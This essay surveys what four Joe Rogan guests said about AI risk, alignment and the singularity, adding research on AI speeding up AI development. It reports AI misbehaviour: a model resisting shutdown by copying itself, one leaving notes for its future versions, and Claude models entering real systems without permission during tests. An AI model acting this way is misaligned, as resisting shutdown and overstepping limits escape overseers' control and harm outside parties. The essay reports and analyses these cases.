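# What Sam Harris, Lex Fridman, Michio Kaku and Duncan Trussell told Joe Rogan about AI risk and the singularity

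## The four guests, their episodes and the ideas they discussed

*The Joe Rogan Experience* is an American interview podcast that Joe Rogan, a comedian and mixed martial arts commentator, has hosted since 2009. Rogan usually talks with one guest for two to four hours, without a script, and publishes the conversation as audio and video. Episode #804 came out in June 2016 and #2481 in spring 2026, an average of just over three numbered episodes a week. Excerpts reach an even wider audience. Glasp's *Sam Harris' Dissection Of Donald Trump (from Joe Rogan Experience #804)* lists 2.4 million views for one clip from #804 about Trump's candidacy.

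AI is usually one of many topics in these episodes. The philosopher Sam Harris talked with Rogan for four and a half hours in June 2016, and *Marathon Man* (Spingies, 2016) outlines the conversation hour by hour. They began with vegetarianism and consciousness, then discussed bioethics, disease and self-driving cars, followed by Trump and Hillary Clinton. They reached AI in the fourth hour, after boxing, zoos and wealth inequality. A written summary of the comedian Duncan Trussell's spring 2026 appearance, *Joe Rogan Experience #2481*, lists UFO videos, war propaganda, CIA surveillance and charity fraud alongside AI safety. A guest's views on AI therefore have to be picked out from a long conversation about other subjects, in which the guest is generally speaking without preparation.

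### The guests

Sam Harris is a philosopher and neuroscientist who works outside the AI laboratories and focuses more on where the technology leads than on how it works. He gave a TED talk called *Can We Build AI Without Losing Control Over It?* and revisited it in an interview that The Singju Post transcribed. He was still discussing the dangers of AI on his own podcast in April 2026, in *Escaping an Anti-Human Future* (Harris, 2026).

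Lex Fridman is the only one of the four who has worked in AI. He did research at MIT on self-driving cars and on how people interact with robots, and he also hosts a podcast. In Swell AI's *Transcript for #1934*, he calls himself "somebody who knows about AI and robotics" and explains to Rogan at some length how engineers train a chatbot.

Michio Kaku is a theoretical physicist at the City College of New York. Tim Ferriss introduces him in *The Tim Ferriss Show Transcripts* as the co-founder of string field theory. His scientific standing is in physics, and he speaks about AI as a populariser.

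Duncan Trussell is a comedian and podcaster who co-created the animated series *The Midnight Gospel* and, according to Apple's *Duncan Trussell*, co-hosted a television show with Rogan in 2013. He knows AI as a keen user. Rogan told Fridman in episode #1934 that Trussell had sent him jokes that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Rogan and the late comedian Mitch Hedberg.

Rogan has also interviewed AI researchers and technology executives. Gizmodo's *Joe Rogan’s Latest Episode Will Make You Question Everything About AI* mentions two of them, the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy and Elon Musk. The investor Marc Andreessen made an optimistic case to Rogan in *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026).

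### The ideas

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can do the full range of intellectual work a human can. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of that work. A chess program is neither, because it is superhuman only at chess. The difference between AGI and superintelligence matters to the arguments about danger because people are used to supervising others about as clever as themselves, but have never supervised something that can consistently outplan them.

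The usual account of how AGI might become superintelligence is the intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that because designing intelligent machines is intellectual work, a machine that beat humans at all intellectual work would also beat them at designing machines. Its successor would be even better at designing them.

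Whether the loop runs away depends on how long each round takes. If the first redesign takes a year and every later one takes half as long as the one before, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years. That sum never passes two, so in theory an unlimited number of generations fits into two years. If every round instead takes a year and brings the same percentage gain, capability compounds like interest, which is fast but still foreseeable. And if improvements become harder to find more quickly than the machines become better at finding them, the process slows down and may stop. Much of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is about which of these cases is closest to the truth.

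Listeners also argued about it in the comments under the guide by Spingies. One suggested that the AI people fear would violate the laws of thermodynamics. Another answered that an AI rewriting its own source code does not grow physically, and compared it to a pianist who builds each day on what they learned the day before. The second commenter has the stronger argument on thermodynamics. But software runs on chips, which need electricity and factories, so physical limits could slow each round of self-improvement even if they don't prevent it.

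The singularity is a predicted point after which machine intelligence changes life too fast and too deeply to foresee. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who works at Google. He predicts a merger, which The Irish Times (2025) describes as a convergence of human and machine intelligence that would end human life as we know it. The newspaper considers the idea "quasi-religious". In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and put the singularity at 2045, and he kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He extrapolates them from exponential growth in computing, and expects people to connect their brains to machines along the way. Someone can accept an intelligence explosion without the merger, or the merger without the explosion, so "the singularity" in a loose conversation may refer to either.

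Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Fridman used the word for two tasks of very different difficulty within a twenty-minute stretch of episode #1934. Early on, he applied it to the stage of training in which human examples steer a chatbot towards answers that make sense to people. Later he said that "AI alignment" had long concerned Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, and others who fear that a superintelligent AI could take over. A chatbot's sensible answers today are weak evidence of what a system would do once it could outwit the people checking it.

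### The episodes

The June 2016 conversation with Harris is almost certainly #804. The Spingies guide gives no episode number, but it dates from 7 June, two days after the Glasp clip numbered #804. The Fridman transcript is undated, but it is about the newly famous ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of November 2022. The episode came 46 episodes before Kaku's of 2 May 2023, which at the show's usual pace puts it around the end of January. The summary of Trussell's #2481 refers to UFO videos expected by 14 April, so the conversation presumably took place shortly before then.

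The Joe Rogan Experience's show notes for Kaku's episode, *#1980* (2023), list a date and a running time of two hours and nineteen minutes. The only subject they list is his book *Quantum Supremacy*, on quantum computers, so they are not evidence of anything he told Rogan about AI.

| Episode | Guest | Date | Main AI subject | Kind of source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| #804 | Sam Harris | Early June 2016 | The rise of AI and its implications for humanity | Hour-by-hour guide by Spingies |
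| #1934 | Lex Fridman | Early 2023 | ChatGPT, its training, and superintelligence | Machine transcript by Swell AI |
| #1980 | Michio Kaku | 2 May 2023 | None in the show notes, which name quantum computers | Show notes from The Joe Rogan Experience |
| #2481 | Duncan Trussell | Spring 2026 | Safety of Anthropic's Mythos model; AI tools that run on a user's own computer and bypass safeguards | Written summary, *Joe Rogan Experience #2481* |

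Some of the four have been on Rogan's show at other times, and a guest's known interest in AI doesn't reliably indicate what they discussed in a given episode. Rogan's *#2078* lists Trussell's credits but no topics. The first twenty minutes of Speak's *#2391*, another machine transcript of a Trussell episode, cover Catholicism, protests in Portland, immigration and homelessness.

### How far to trust the transcripts

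Software produces most transcripts of the show by converting the audio to text and estimating where the speaker changes. Many of the errors are harmless because a reader can correct them. In the Swell AI transcript, for example, ChatGPT appears as "Chad GPT" and "charge a PT", the writer Hunter S. Thompson becomes "Hunter Estombson", and the speakers have numbers instead of names.

Wrong speaker labels are a bigger problem because the text still reads smoothly. About a quarter of an hour into #1934, Rogan tries to remember a film with Jodie Foster. The next block is all under Fridman's number, but two people are plainly talking in it. It contains the title (*Contact*), a comparison between ChatGPT and the film's first signals from space, the suggestion that these are signals from a real general AI, and then the reply "well that's the thing". The comparison is probably Rogan's and the cautious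 reply Fridman's, since the text under Fridman's number goes on to question how much ChatGPT really understands. A reader who trusted the label would think that Fridman, the trained researcher, had welcomed ChatGPT as the first sign of AGI.

The speaker labels are a bigger problem at the end of the same block. There, a question about what happens if the AI starts manipulating people with its answers is followed, under Rogan's number, by the prediction that it will manipulate world governments. If the two labels are swapped, Rogan asked the question and Fridman made the prediction. Only the recording can settle who made it.

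Speak's software prints "Ai" in place of many ordinary words, which is particularly annoying for anyone researching this subject. A line in which Rogan evidently wants to give long-settled immigrants a route to citizenship appears as "Ai them a pathway to citizenship". A search for AI therefore returns hits throughout a conversation about border policy, while the first real mention of artificial intelligence, just after the twenty-minute mark, sounds like an advertisement. Automatic summaries can contain worse errors. Speak's summary of *#2270*, an episode with the comedian Bridget Phetasy, tentatively identifies the guest as Michael Malice.

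Clips have the opposite weakness, because they reproduce the words accurately but leave out the context. According to that same summary, Rogan and his guest discussed how clips often become more popular than the full episodes. Harris had already had this problem in 2016. A commenter under the guide by Spingies complained that a news article had used the episode to suggest Harris might support Trump, and another pointed out that Harris had said several times in the same passage that he was voting for Clinton. Talk about AI is at least as easy to take out of context, because guests often describe a catastrophe that would follow from some assumption, and a one-minute clip can leave the assumption out.

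### Rogan on regulation

Rogan's own clearest view on policy comes from #2331, released on 3 June 2025, with the podcaster Jesse Michels. A few weeks earlier, House Republicans had added a clause to President Trump's "big, beautiful" tax bill that would ban states and localities from regulating AI for ten years. Brown and O'Brien reported in *Trump’s ‘big, beautiful’ bill could block states from regulating AI* (2025) that the move outraged state governments. Rogan also objected. Shortform's *#2331* records his concern, and a forum user, Michael_2358 (2025), in *Joe Rogan on AI Safety*, thought he was "astonished and appalled".

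Rogan's reasons had more to do with the machines than with the rights of states. He had been telling Michels about a study in which an AI left notes for future versions of itself, and about another AI that began uploading itself elsewhere when told to shut down. Shortform cautions that such behaviour can come from how developers program and optimise a system, without any desire to survive. That is a fair point about motive, but it does little to weaken the case for oversight, because a system that resists shutdown is a problem whatever the cause. Michels suggested that a panel of experts should review major AI breakthroughs. Rogan's complaint was about a ban on making rules, so it doesn't show what rules he would want.

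Michael_2358 was surprised that Rogan did not connect the clause with the investors who backed Trump. One of them, Andreessen, had recently been on the show celebrating Trump's election because he opposed the Biden administration's approach to regulating AI. The forum user thought such investors had probably put the clause in the bill, but this was a guess. Congress passed the bill without the ban. *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation*, a letter from the following week, regrets the omission, arguing that a shifting patchwork of state laws would hamper innovation and bring smaller benefits. This argument is strongest if a national law is coming. Without one, a ban on state rules would mean ten years with few AI-specific rules of any sort, which is what Rogan was reacting to.

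Rogan's views on AI have been mixed since then. In September 2026 he spoke of a "crazy hope" that AI would become capable of taking over government work, which Scribner (2026), in *Joe Rogan's "crazy" idea for ending all wars*, presented as his idea for stopping war. Less than two weeks later, West (2026) reported in *Controversial Podcaster Joe Rogan Issues Terrifying Warning About Future of AI* that he was worried about the technology's growth, despite Trump's position on it. On another podcast he had wondered whether Jesus might return as an AI, a remark that The New York Times' *Could AI be the next Jesus* placed among similar speculation. His hope and his worry are hard to act on together, because a government that had handed its work to an AI would be in a poor position to regulate one.

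## Sam Harris: a superintelligence could escape human control

Late in a June 2016 conversation on Rogan's show, someone asked how to end global poverty, and Harris's answer was artificial intelligence. 33rd Square's *Sam Harris On Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a blog report from the following month, quotes part of that answer. The report doesn't number the episode, but its date and the order of the topics fit the outline by Spingies.

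Harris began with the benefits, saying that an advanced AI would be "the ultimate wealth-creation device" and that in the right political and economic system nobody would need to work to survive. He asked whether we have such a system. He then described a machine that rewrites its own source code and keeps getting better at learning. With internet access it would have all human knowledge at once, and every day it would do thousands of years of human intellectual work. Harris thought that our intuitions don't capture how powerful this would be, and he saw no reason to think it impossible. He and Rogan also discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol three months earlier.

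Rogan's side is mostly missing, because 33rd Square quotes only Harris and Spingies lists only topics. Listeners who commented under the Spingies guide disagreed about how much he challenges his guests. One complained that he accepts whatever they are peddling, while another thought he pushes back and readily admits he might be wrong.

One of Harris's premises in 2016 was that people will never stop improving their machines. Rogan had made this point to him in a 2013 conversation, recorded in Swell AI's *Transcript for #410*. Rogan said that phones, laptops and cars improve every year and that nobody ever decides a phone is good enough. "It's never gonna stop," he said. He was wondering whether religion had held people together long enough to invent the internet, and Harris took up the point about religion.

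### The argument in the TED talk

In the same month as the Rogan episode, Harris (2016), in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, gave a TED audience the full version. He challenged anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming to find a fault in one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is information processing in a physical system. Brains consist of atoms and can think flexibly about many subjects, so other arrangements of atoms should be able to do it too.
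2. People will keep improving their machines. They want to cure Alzheimer's and cancer and to understand the economy and the climate, and only something like a nuclear war or an asteroid would stop them for good.
3. Humans are nowhere near the upper limit of intelligence. Harris placed the mathematician John von Neumann at one end of the known range and a chicken at the other, and thought it overwhelmingly likely that the scale continues far beyond von Neumann.

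If all three hold, people will eventually build machines smarter than themselves. Those machines will then improve themselves, and Good's intelligence explosion could escape our control. Harris added that the pace doesn't matter, since any progress at all is enough. That doesn't quite follow, because a quantity can rise forever and still stay below a ceiling. The sum ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, for example, never exceeds 1. The human brain proves that physics allows human-level intelligence, but not that any particular engineering method will reach it. Ten years of rapid progress since the talk have made a permanent stall below that level look much less likely.

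The three assumptions lead to superintelligence, but they don't show that it would be dangerous. Harris's concern was that machines might become so much more competent than people that the slightest difference between their goals and ours could destroy us. He rejected the picture of malicious robots and compared the danger with how people treat ants. We don't hate ants, and we sometimes step over them on the pavement, but when a colony is in the way of a new building, we destroy it without a second thought. A machine could treat people with similar disregard, whether or not it was conscious.

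One difference is that AI developers are trying to make their systems care about people, whereas nobody designed humans to care about ants. Harris answered that the developers may not get to learn from their mistakes, because with a superintelligent system that can change itself, "we only have one chance to get the initial conditions right". This is probably the most contestable step in the talk. It holds if the machine's abilities jump suddenly, but it is much weaker if they grow slowly enough for people to correct one version's faults in the next.

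Harris worried about even a perfectly obedient superintelligence. It would end drudgery and most intellectual work, but under the present economic system a few trillionaires might own the proceeds while everyone else was "free to starve". Lex Fridman also worries about concentrated power. Harris thought that even a rumour of a superintelligence in Silicon Valley could make Russia or China panic, because it could be used to wage war with unprecedented power.

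Harris also answered two common reassurances. To people who say superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away, he replied that nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build it safely, so the distance alone shouldn't reassure us. He borrowed the computer scientist Stuart Russell's analogy that people would start preparing if aliens announced they would arrive in 50 years. Others say the machines will share our values because we will attach them to our brains, an idea close to Kurzweil's merger. Harris replied that people usually settle whether a technology is safe before putting it inside their heads. A superintelligence by itself is also probably easier to build than one joined to a human mind, and companies in a race will do the easier thing first.

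Harris admitted he had no solution. He suggested something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race and align a superintelligence with human interests.

### Twenty thousand years in a week

The most memorable example in the talk concerns speed alone. Harris imagined a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he said, so the machine should think about a million times faster than the people who built it. If it runs for a week:

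1 week × 1,000,000 = 1,000,000 weeks

1,000,000 weeks ÷ 52.2 weeks per year ≈ 19,200 years

Harris rounded this to 20,000 years. The same multiplication gives about 2,700 years of work per day, which matches the "thousands of years" he mentioned to Rogan. Over six months it gives 500,000 years, which is how far ahead he thought a six-month lead would put the winner of the race.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that faster circuits mean equally faster thought. A thought takes many successive steps. If a machine needs a thousand times as many steps as a brain does, it thinks only a thousand times faster and does 19 years of thinking in a week. It also needs enough chips and electricity to run the whole team at full speed. A developer could instead run a million copies at human speed, which would produce the same total hours of thought. But each copy would have had only a week to think,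 so this would help little with a problem where every step depends on the one before.

The larger assumption is that research consists entirely of thinking. Suppose a fraction *p* of a project is thought, which becomes *s* times faster, and the rest is waiting for experiments, which take as long as ever. The whole project then speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If 90 percent of a project is thought and *s* is a million, the project goes just under ten times faster. A hundred-day project still takes ten days, because cells have to grow and parts have to arrive. If 99 percent is thought, the project goes just under a hundred times faster, so a week produces almost two years of progress.

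A fast mind could get around some of this by choosing its experiments more carefully or replacing them with simulations, and mathematics needs hardly any experiments. So the figure of 20,000 years may be about right for pure mathematics but far too high for medicine. AI research falls in between, since its experiments are training runs that occupy scarce chips for days or weeks. But Harris's worry about control doesn't depend on a millionfold speedup. A machine that thought only a hundred times faster than its supervisors would have the equivalent of nearly two years to plan for every week they had to check on it.

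### The debate with Marc Andreessen

Harris debated the dangers of AI with the investor Marc Andreessen in 2023. According to a summary of the debate by Summify's software, they agreed that intelligence is inherently good and a primary driver of human progress.

Andreessen objected that an AI is not like an evolved organism. Natural selection gave animals a drive to survive and compete, and software has no such history. A machine might therefore be brilliant at solving problems and want nothing for itself. Harris replied that general intelligence implies autonomy and the ability to form goals that nobody foresaw. He also argued that a competent system could be dangerous without malice if its aims didn't match ours.

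The first part of that reply is too strong. Being able to solve any problem doesn't by definition include choosing which problems to solve, and chatbots already answer questions on almost every subject without pursuing a project of their own. The second part is more convincing because it doesn't require the machine to have goals of its own. People give AI systems goals all the time, and a system that pursues an assigned task persistently enough has a reason to acquire whatever the task requires and to get around obstacles. Even if Andreessen is right that machines lack animal drives, that wouldn't make them safe.

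The debate also covered whether people could simply unplug a dangerous system. The worry is that society could come to depend on AI as it does on other critical infrastructure, so that switching it off would be a disaster. Another topic was the unexpectedly sophisticated moral reasoning of large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots, which may reflect the human writing they learned from. This is some comfort, since ants have never been able to explain their values to people. However, a system can describe what people value without acting on those values.

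In May 2026, according to Andreessen and Rogan, Andreessen still expected AI's long-term effects to be overwhelmingly positive, and preferred to see AI as adding to human thinking instead of replacing it. That description fits chatbots better than the AI agents they discussed in the same conversation, which carry out tasks with much less supervision.

Another objection is that physics sets hard limits on computation and energy. The science writer Adam Becker discussed it on StarTalk, in an episode whose listed topics include why Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, has already hit physical and economic limits. Harris had anticipated this objection in his TED talk, where he said that his argument needs neither Moore's law nor exponential progress. His reply works better against the claim that superintelligence is impossible, particularly since the brain runs on about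 20 watts, than against the claim that progress will be slow. Slow progress would give people the time to correct mistakes that Harris fears they won't have.

### Harris's view in 2025 and 2026

In 2016 Harris argued that it didn't matter when superintelligence would arrive, but by 2025 the timing had become one of his reasons for alarm. In The Singju Post's *ChatGPT Could Be The Start Of The End!*, Steven Bartlett asks him where he stands six years after the TED talk, and Harris replies that he can't say he is optimistic. Syntheticzero's *The Spiritual Crisis of Modern Intelligence* (2025) summarises an October 2025 interview with Shane Smith in which Harris warned about unaligned AI. That month his own podcast, Making Sense, previewed a series on AI in which he speaks of "a tightrope walk to perform successfully now", in this generation and "not a hundred years from now".

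His April 2026 conversation with Tristan Harris, a technology ethicist who is not related to him, was largely about politics. Sam Harris lists topics including the race between AI laboratories, possible coordination between the United States and China, and technology executives who seem indifferent to the risk of extinction. He also lists the "intelligence curse", the idea that governments and companies will have less reason to look after people once they no longer need their work. The Singju Post adds that the two compared the present with the Cold War, when the film *The Day After* changed how people thought about nuclear war, and called for global guardrails before the chance for political action passes. Sam Harris had raised the arms race and the trillionaires in 2016, so this is mostly a change of emphasis.

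### Is AI speeding up AI research?

When Harris gave his talk, the claim that machines would help to improve machines was a prediction. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has since tried to measure it at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work with unusual access. METR's staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic.

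METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Measure of the speed-up | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
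| The same, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, a doubling of Anthropic's pace would have been an increase of only about 20 percent without AI's help.

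This is good evidence that the feedback loop has started, but much weaker evidence that it will run away. If progress stays at twice its earlier speed, ten years of progress takes five years. An explosion requires the speedup to keep growing. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, goes further, writing that a "naive extrapolation" puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear, and one rough doubling is not much to extrapolate from.

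Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it because it said the information could speed up other developers.

Faster research is also separate from losing control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, even though it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

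### Harm without malice

Some evidence now supports Harris's comparison with ants too. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems without permission during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. Anthropic found that the models tended to discount evidence that their surroundings were real, and that they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of their task.

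Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no attempt to hide what had happened and no coordination with other AI systems. The incident resembles what Harris described, since a competent system caused harm by giving too little weight to the people in its way. It also supports the stronger part of his reply to Andreessen, because the testers set the goals.

The company first thought the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning parts of the worst incident with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped. Harris's builder, by contrast, knows the ants are there and carries on.

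The incidents are also much smaller than the scenario in the TED talk. They began with a human mistake, and people could still stop the tests and correct the setup. A search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. The incidents don't suggest that developers get only one chance, since two newer models took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs of a simulated test, compared with roughly 80 percent for the worst earlier model. It is less reassuring that Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe in models far less capable than the one Harris fears.

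## Lex Fridman and Michio Kaku: how chatbots work and where the danger lies

In 2016 Harris warned about a machine that nobody had built, but by early 2023 Rogan was worried about one that existed. He opened episode #1934 by asking Lex Fridman what his "AI people" had done, and said that ChatGPT scared him. About three months later Michio Kaku told him that chatbots only cut up and rearrange what humans have already written. It matters whose description was better, because Fridman's leads to worries about who controls the technology and Kaku's to worries about false information.

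### How Fridman explained ChatGPT

In Swell AI's transcript, Fridman starts with GPT-3, a neural network with 175 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. He compares it to a giant brain that OpenAI went on to train in different ways, but says little about how the brain first learned anything. That happens in pre-training, when the network processes an enormous amount of text, most of it from the internet, and predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. If it gave the correct token a probability of *p*, its penalty is

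−ln *p*

A probability of one half gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a penalty of 4.6. The training software adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, then repeats this over hundreds of billions of tokens.

Fridman thought that GPT-3 was impressive but "dumb in a lot of ways", and he credited three additions for the improvement in ChatGPT.

1. **Programming code.** Fridman thought that code had taught the model "something like reasoning", because programs are full of logic, sequence and cause and effect. To write sensibly about a war, for example, a model has to keep track of the fact that it starts before it ends.
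2. **Human examples.** People wrote a fairly small set of good dialogues and answers, and OpenAI trained the network to imitate them. Fridman compared this to pointing the Titanic in the right direction.
3. **Human rankings.** The model produced several answers to the same question and people ranked them. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

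Fridman presented the first point as an intuition, and later research gives it some support. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) found that adding code to pre-training improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 percent in relative terms. That gain is too small to explain most of the difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT.

His account of the rankings omits an important step. People can't rank the huge number of answers that a model produces during reinforcement learning, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

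1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

If A scores two points more than B, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 88 percent of the time. Ranking five answers, as in Fridman's example, gives ten such comparisons. Training then adjusts the chatbot to score higher on the reward model, so it learns to give answers that people would probably rate highly. These answers aren't always true, because a rater may prefer a confident mistake to an honest "I don't know".

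OpenAI had described this method for InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors supplied the examples and rankings. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. This supports Fridman's main point that the model already had most of its knowledge and the later training made it useful.

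He was less reliable on size. The figure of 175 billion parameters is for GPT-3, and OpenAI has not published one for ChatGPT. He and Rogan also discussed whether something dramatic might happen at 500 billion parameters, but Google had already announced PaLM, a model with 540 billion, in April 2022.

### Rogan's alarm

Fridman admitted that researchers were still "intuiting why this works so well". This bothered Rogan more than anything in the technical explanation. He said it was too close to human thinking, and it reminded him of *Ex Machina*, a film in which a robot makes a man fall in love with her.

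Rogan was right that engineers don't fully understand these networks, though their ignorance is narrower than it may sound. They know exactly how they train a network, because they write the procedure, but they can't read the finished parameters and say why the model gave one answer instead of another. Medicine has often been in a similar position. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out its mechanism, and they could do so fairly safely because they could observe its effects on patients. Observation is less reassuring for an AI that might recognise a test and behave differently in it, so Rogan's unease was reasonable even though ChatGPT itself was not very dangerous.

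### A secret superintelligence

Fridman's own worry was about the people who build the first superintelligence. He asked Rogan to imagine them in a boardroom with an unreleased system that could answer any question, plan how to make a lot of money, and work out how to manipulate other governments into agreements that benefit its owners. They could then slip it onto everyone's phone through an app like TikTok, where it would seem to do good while "controlling the population".

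Harris feared a machine that escapes its makers' control, but this scenario could happen even if the machine does exactly what its makers ask. Better alignment would make it worse, because an obedient system is more useful to people with bad intentions. Fridman said the control might be deliberate or accidental. A company could, for example, set a system to maximise the time people spend on an app and unintentionally shape their politics.

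Secrecy makes the scenario hard to deal with. Voters and regulators can respond to a product they know about, but here they would see only an app that had become unusually persuasive.

### Were Fridman's hopes justified?

One of Fridman's two reasons for optimism was that the methods were widely known and getting cheaper, so "basically anybody can do this", and if most people are good, they won't allow power to become centralised. But less than three minutes earlier, he had told Rogan that only a large company could train such a system. He had also complained that large companies get nervous and make their chatbots less interesting.

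Both statements about who can build AI make sense if we distinguish training a model from running it. Training still takes a rich company, but that company can publish the finished parameters as an open-weight model, which anyone may download. Mistral did this in October 2026 with a trillion-parameter model, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Not everyone who downloads the model can run it, however. At one byte per parameter, it fills a terabyte of memory, so running it takes thirteen chips with 80 gigabytes each.

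Open models are also good enough to compete. Amazon released one called Ergo in December 2026. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo scored 65 percent on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 85 percent. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests.

So Fridman was largely right that the technology would spread, and this makes a monopoly on everyday AI unlikely. But it does much less to stop a few people in a boardroom from secretly controlling a superintelligence. The best open models are some months behind the best public ones, and the leading laboratories have stronger systems that they haven't released. The public would therefore have to defend itself against a secret superintelligence with older, weaker models. Wide access also gives the technology to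 the minority of people who aren't good.

He also hoped that Sam Altman and others at OpenAI really cared about the danger, and said they had been among the first to raise the alarm. Someone in the studio then observed that they were concerned while they were building AI.

OpenAI's later conduct gives this hope some support. In November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

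Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which comes directly from the pre-training penalty:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and better predictors score lower. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The history Fridman gave Rogan supports Kaplan. People preferred the small InstructGPT model to GPT-3 because of its later training, although GPT-3 is a hundred times larger and predicts text better.

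The proposal also deals with a different danger from the one in Fridman's story. It concerns machines that humans can't control, while his story is about executives who have too much control over one. An executive may sincerely fear losing control of a machine and still be tempted by the power of controlling it. A limit on ability would help with both dangers if it kept anyone from building the superintelligence, but it would not restrict who uses systems below the limit or what for. Outside inspection of the models that companies run internally would be a more direct protection.

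### Kaku: essays glued together with tape

Rogan introduced the subject to Kaku by describing ChatGPT as a program that scours the entire internet for answers. OGJRE's *Michio Kaku on Quantum Computing and AI Chat-bots*, a transcript of a clip, doesn't label the speakers, but SlashGear's *Physicist Dr. Michio Kaku Says This Technology Will Revolutionize AI Chat-Bots* places the conversation in episode #1980 and identifies who said several of the main lines.

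Kaku said that a chatbot takes existing essays from the web, splices them together and passes off the result as its own. He compared it to students who plagiarise term papers. Scientists value new ideas that change how we see the world, he said, and "none of that comes from a chatbot". He also said that chatbots can't tell what is correct. If a teenager posts science fiction as fact, a chatbot may mix it in with sound articles, and no fact-checker will catch it.

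Kaku used his best-known phrase for chatbots, "glorified tape recorders," with CNN's Fareed Zakaria in August 2023 rather than with Rogan (Hetzner, 2023, *Top physicist says chatbots are just ‘glorified tape recorders’*).

The description of splicing gets the mechanism wrong. A chatbot of that period produced its answer one token at a time, using probabilities encoded in its parameters during training, and had no library of essays to cut up. Such a model can memorise a passage and repeat it, but most of its sentences are new. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible sequences of twenty tokens, and the internet contains only a tiny fraction of them.

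The Brogan Report's *Episode 1980*, an unsigned critique, makes the same correction and adds that Kaku's mistake led him to expect the wrong kinds of failure. That seems right, because a language model can invent a court case or a reference that appears in no source, whereas a plagiarist's errors come from bad sources.

The critique is unfair to accuse Rogan of letting everything pass. When Kaku said that all a chatbot does is rearrange essays, someone, evidently Rogan, replied, "that's all it does now". Rogan didn't know enough to dispute Kaku's account of how chatbots work, but he noticed that Kaku was treating the limits of a new technology as permanent.

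### Have models produced anything new?

New sentences are easy to produce, so a fairer test of Kaku's claim is whether AI can produce ideas that are both new and right. Computer scientists now have good examples. One involves the minimum spanning tree problem, which is to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as cables between villages. For decades nobody knew a method that made no random choices and was guaranteed to take time proportional to the number of possible links.

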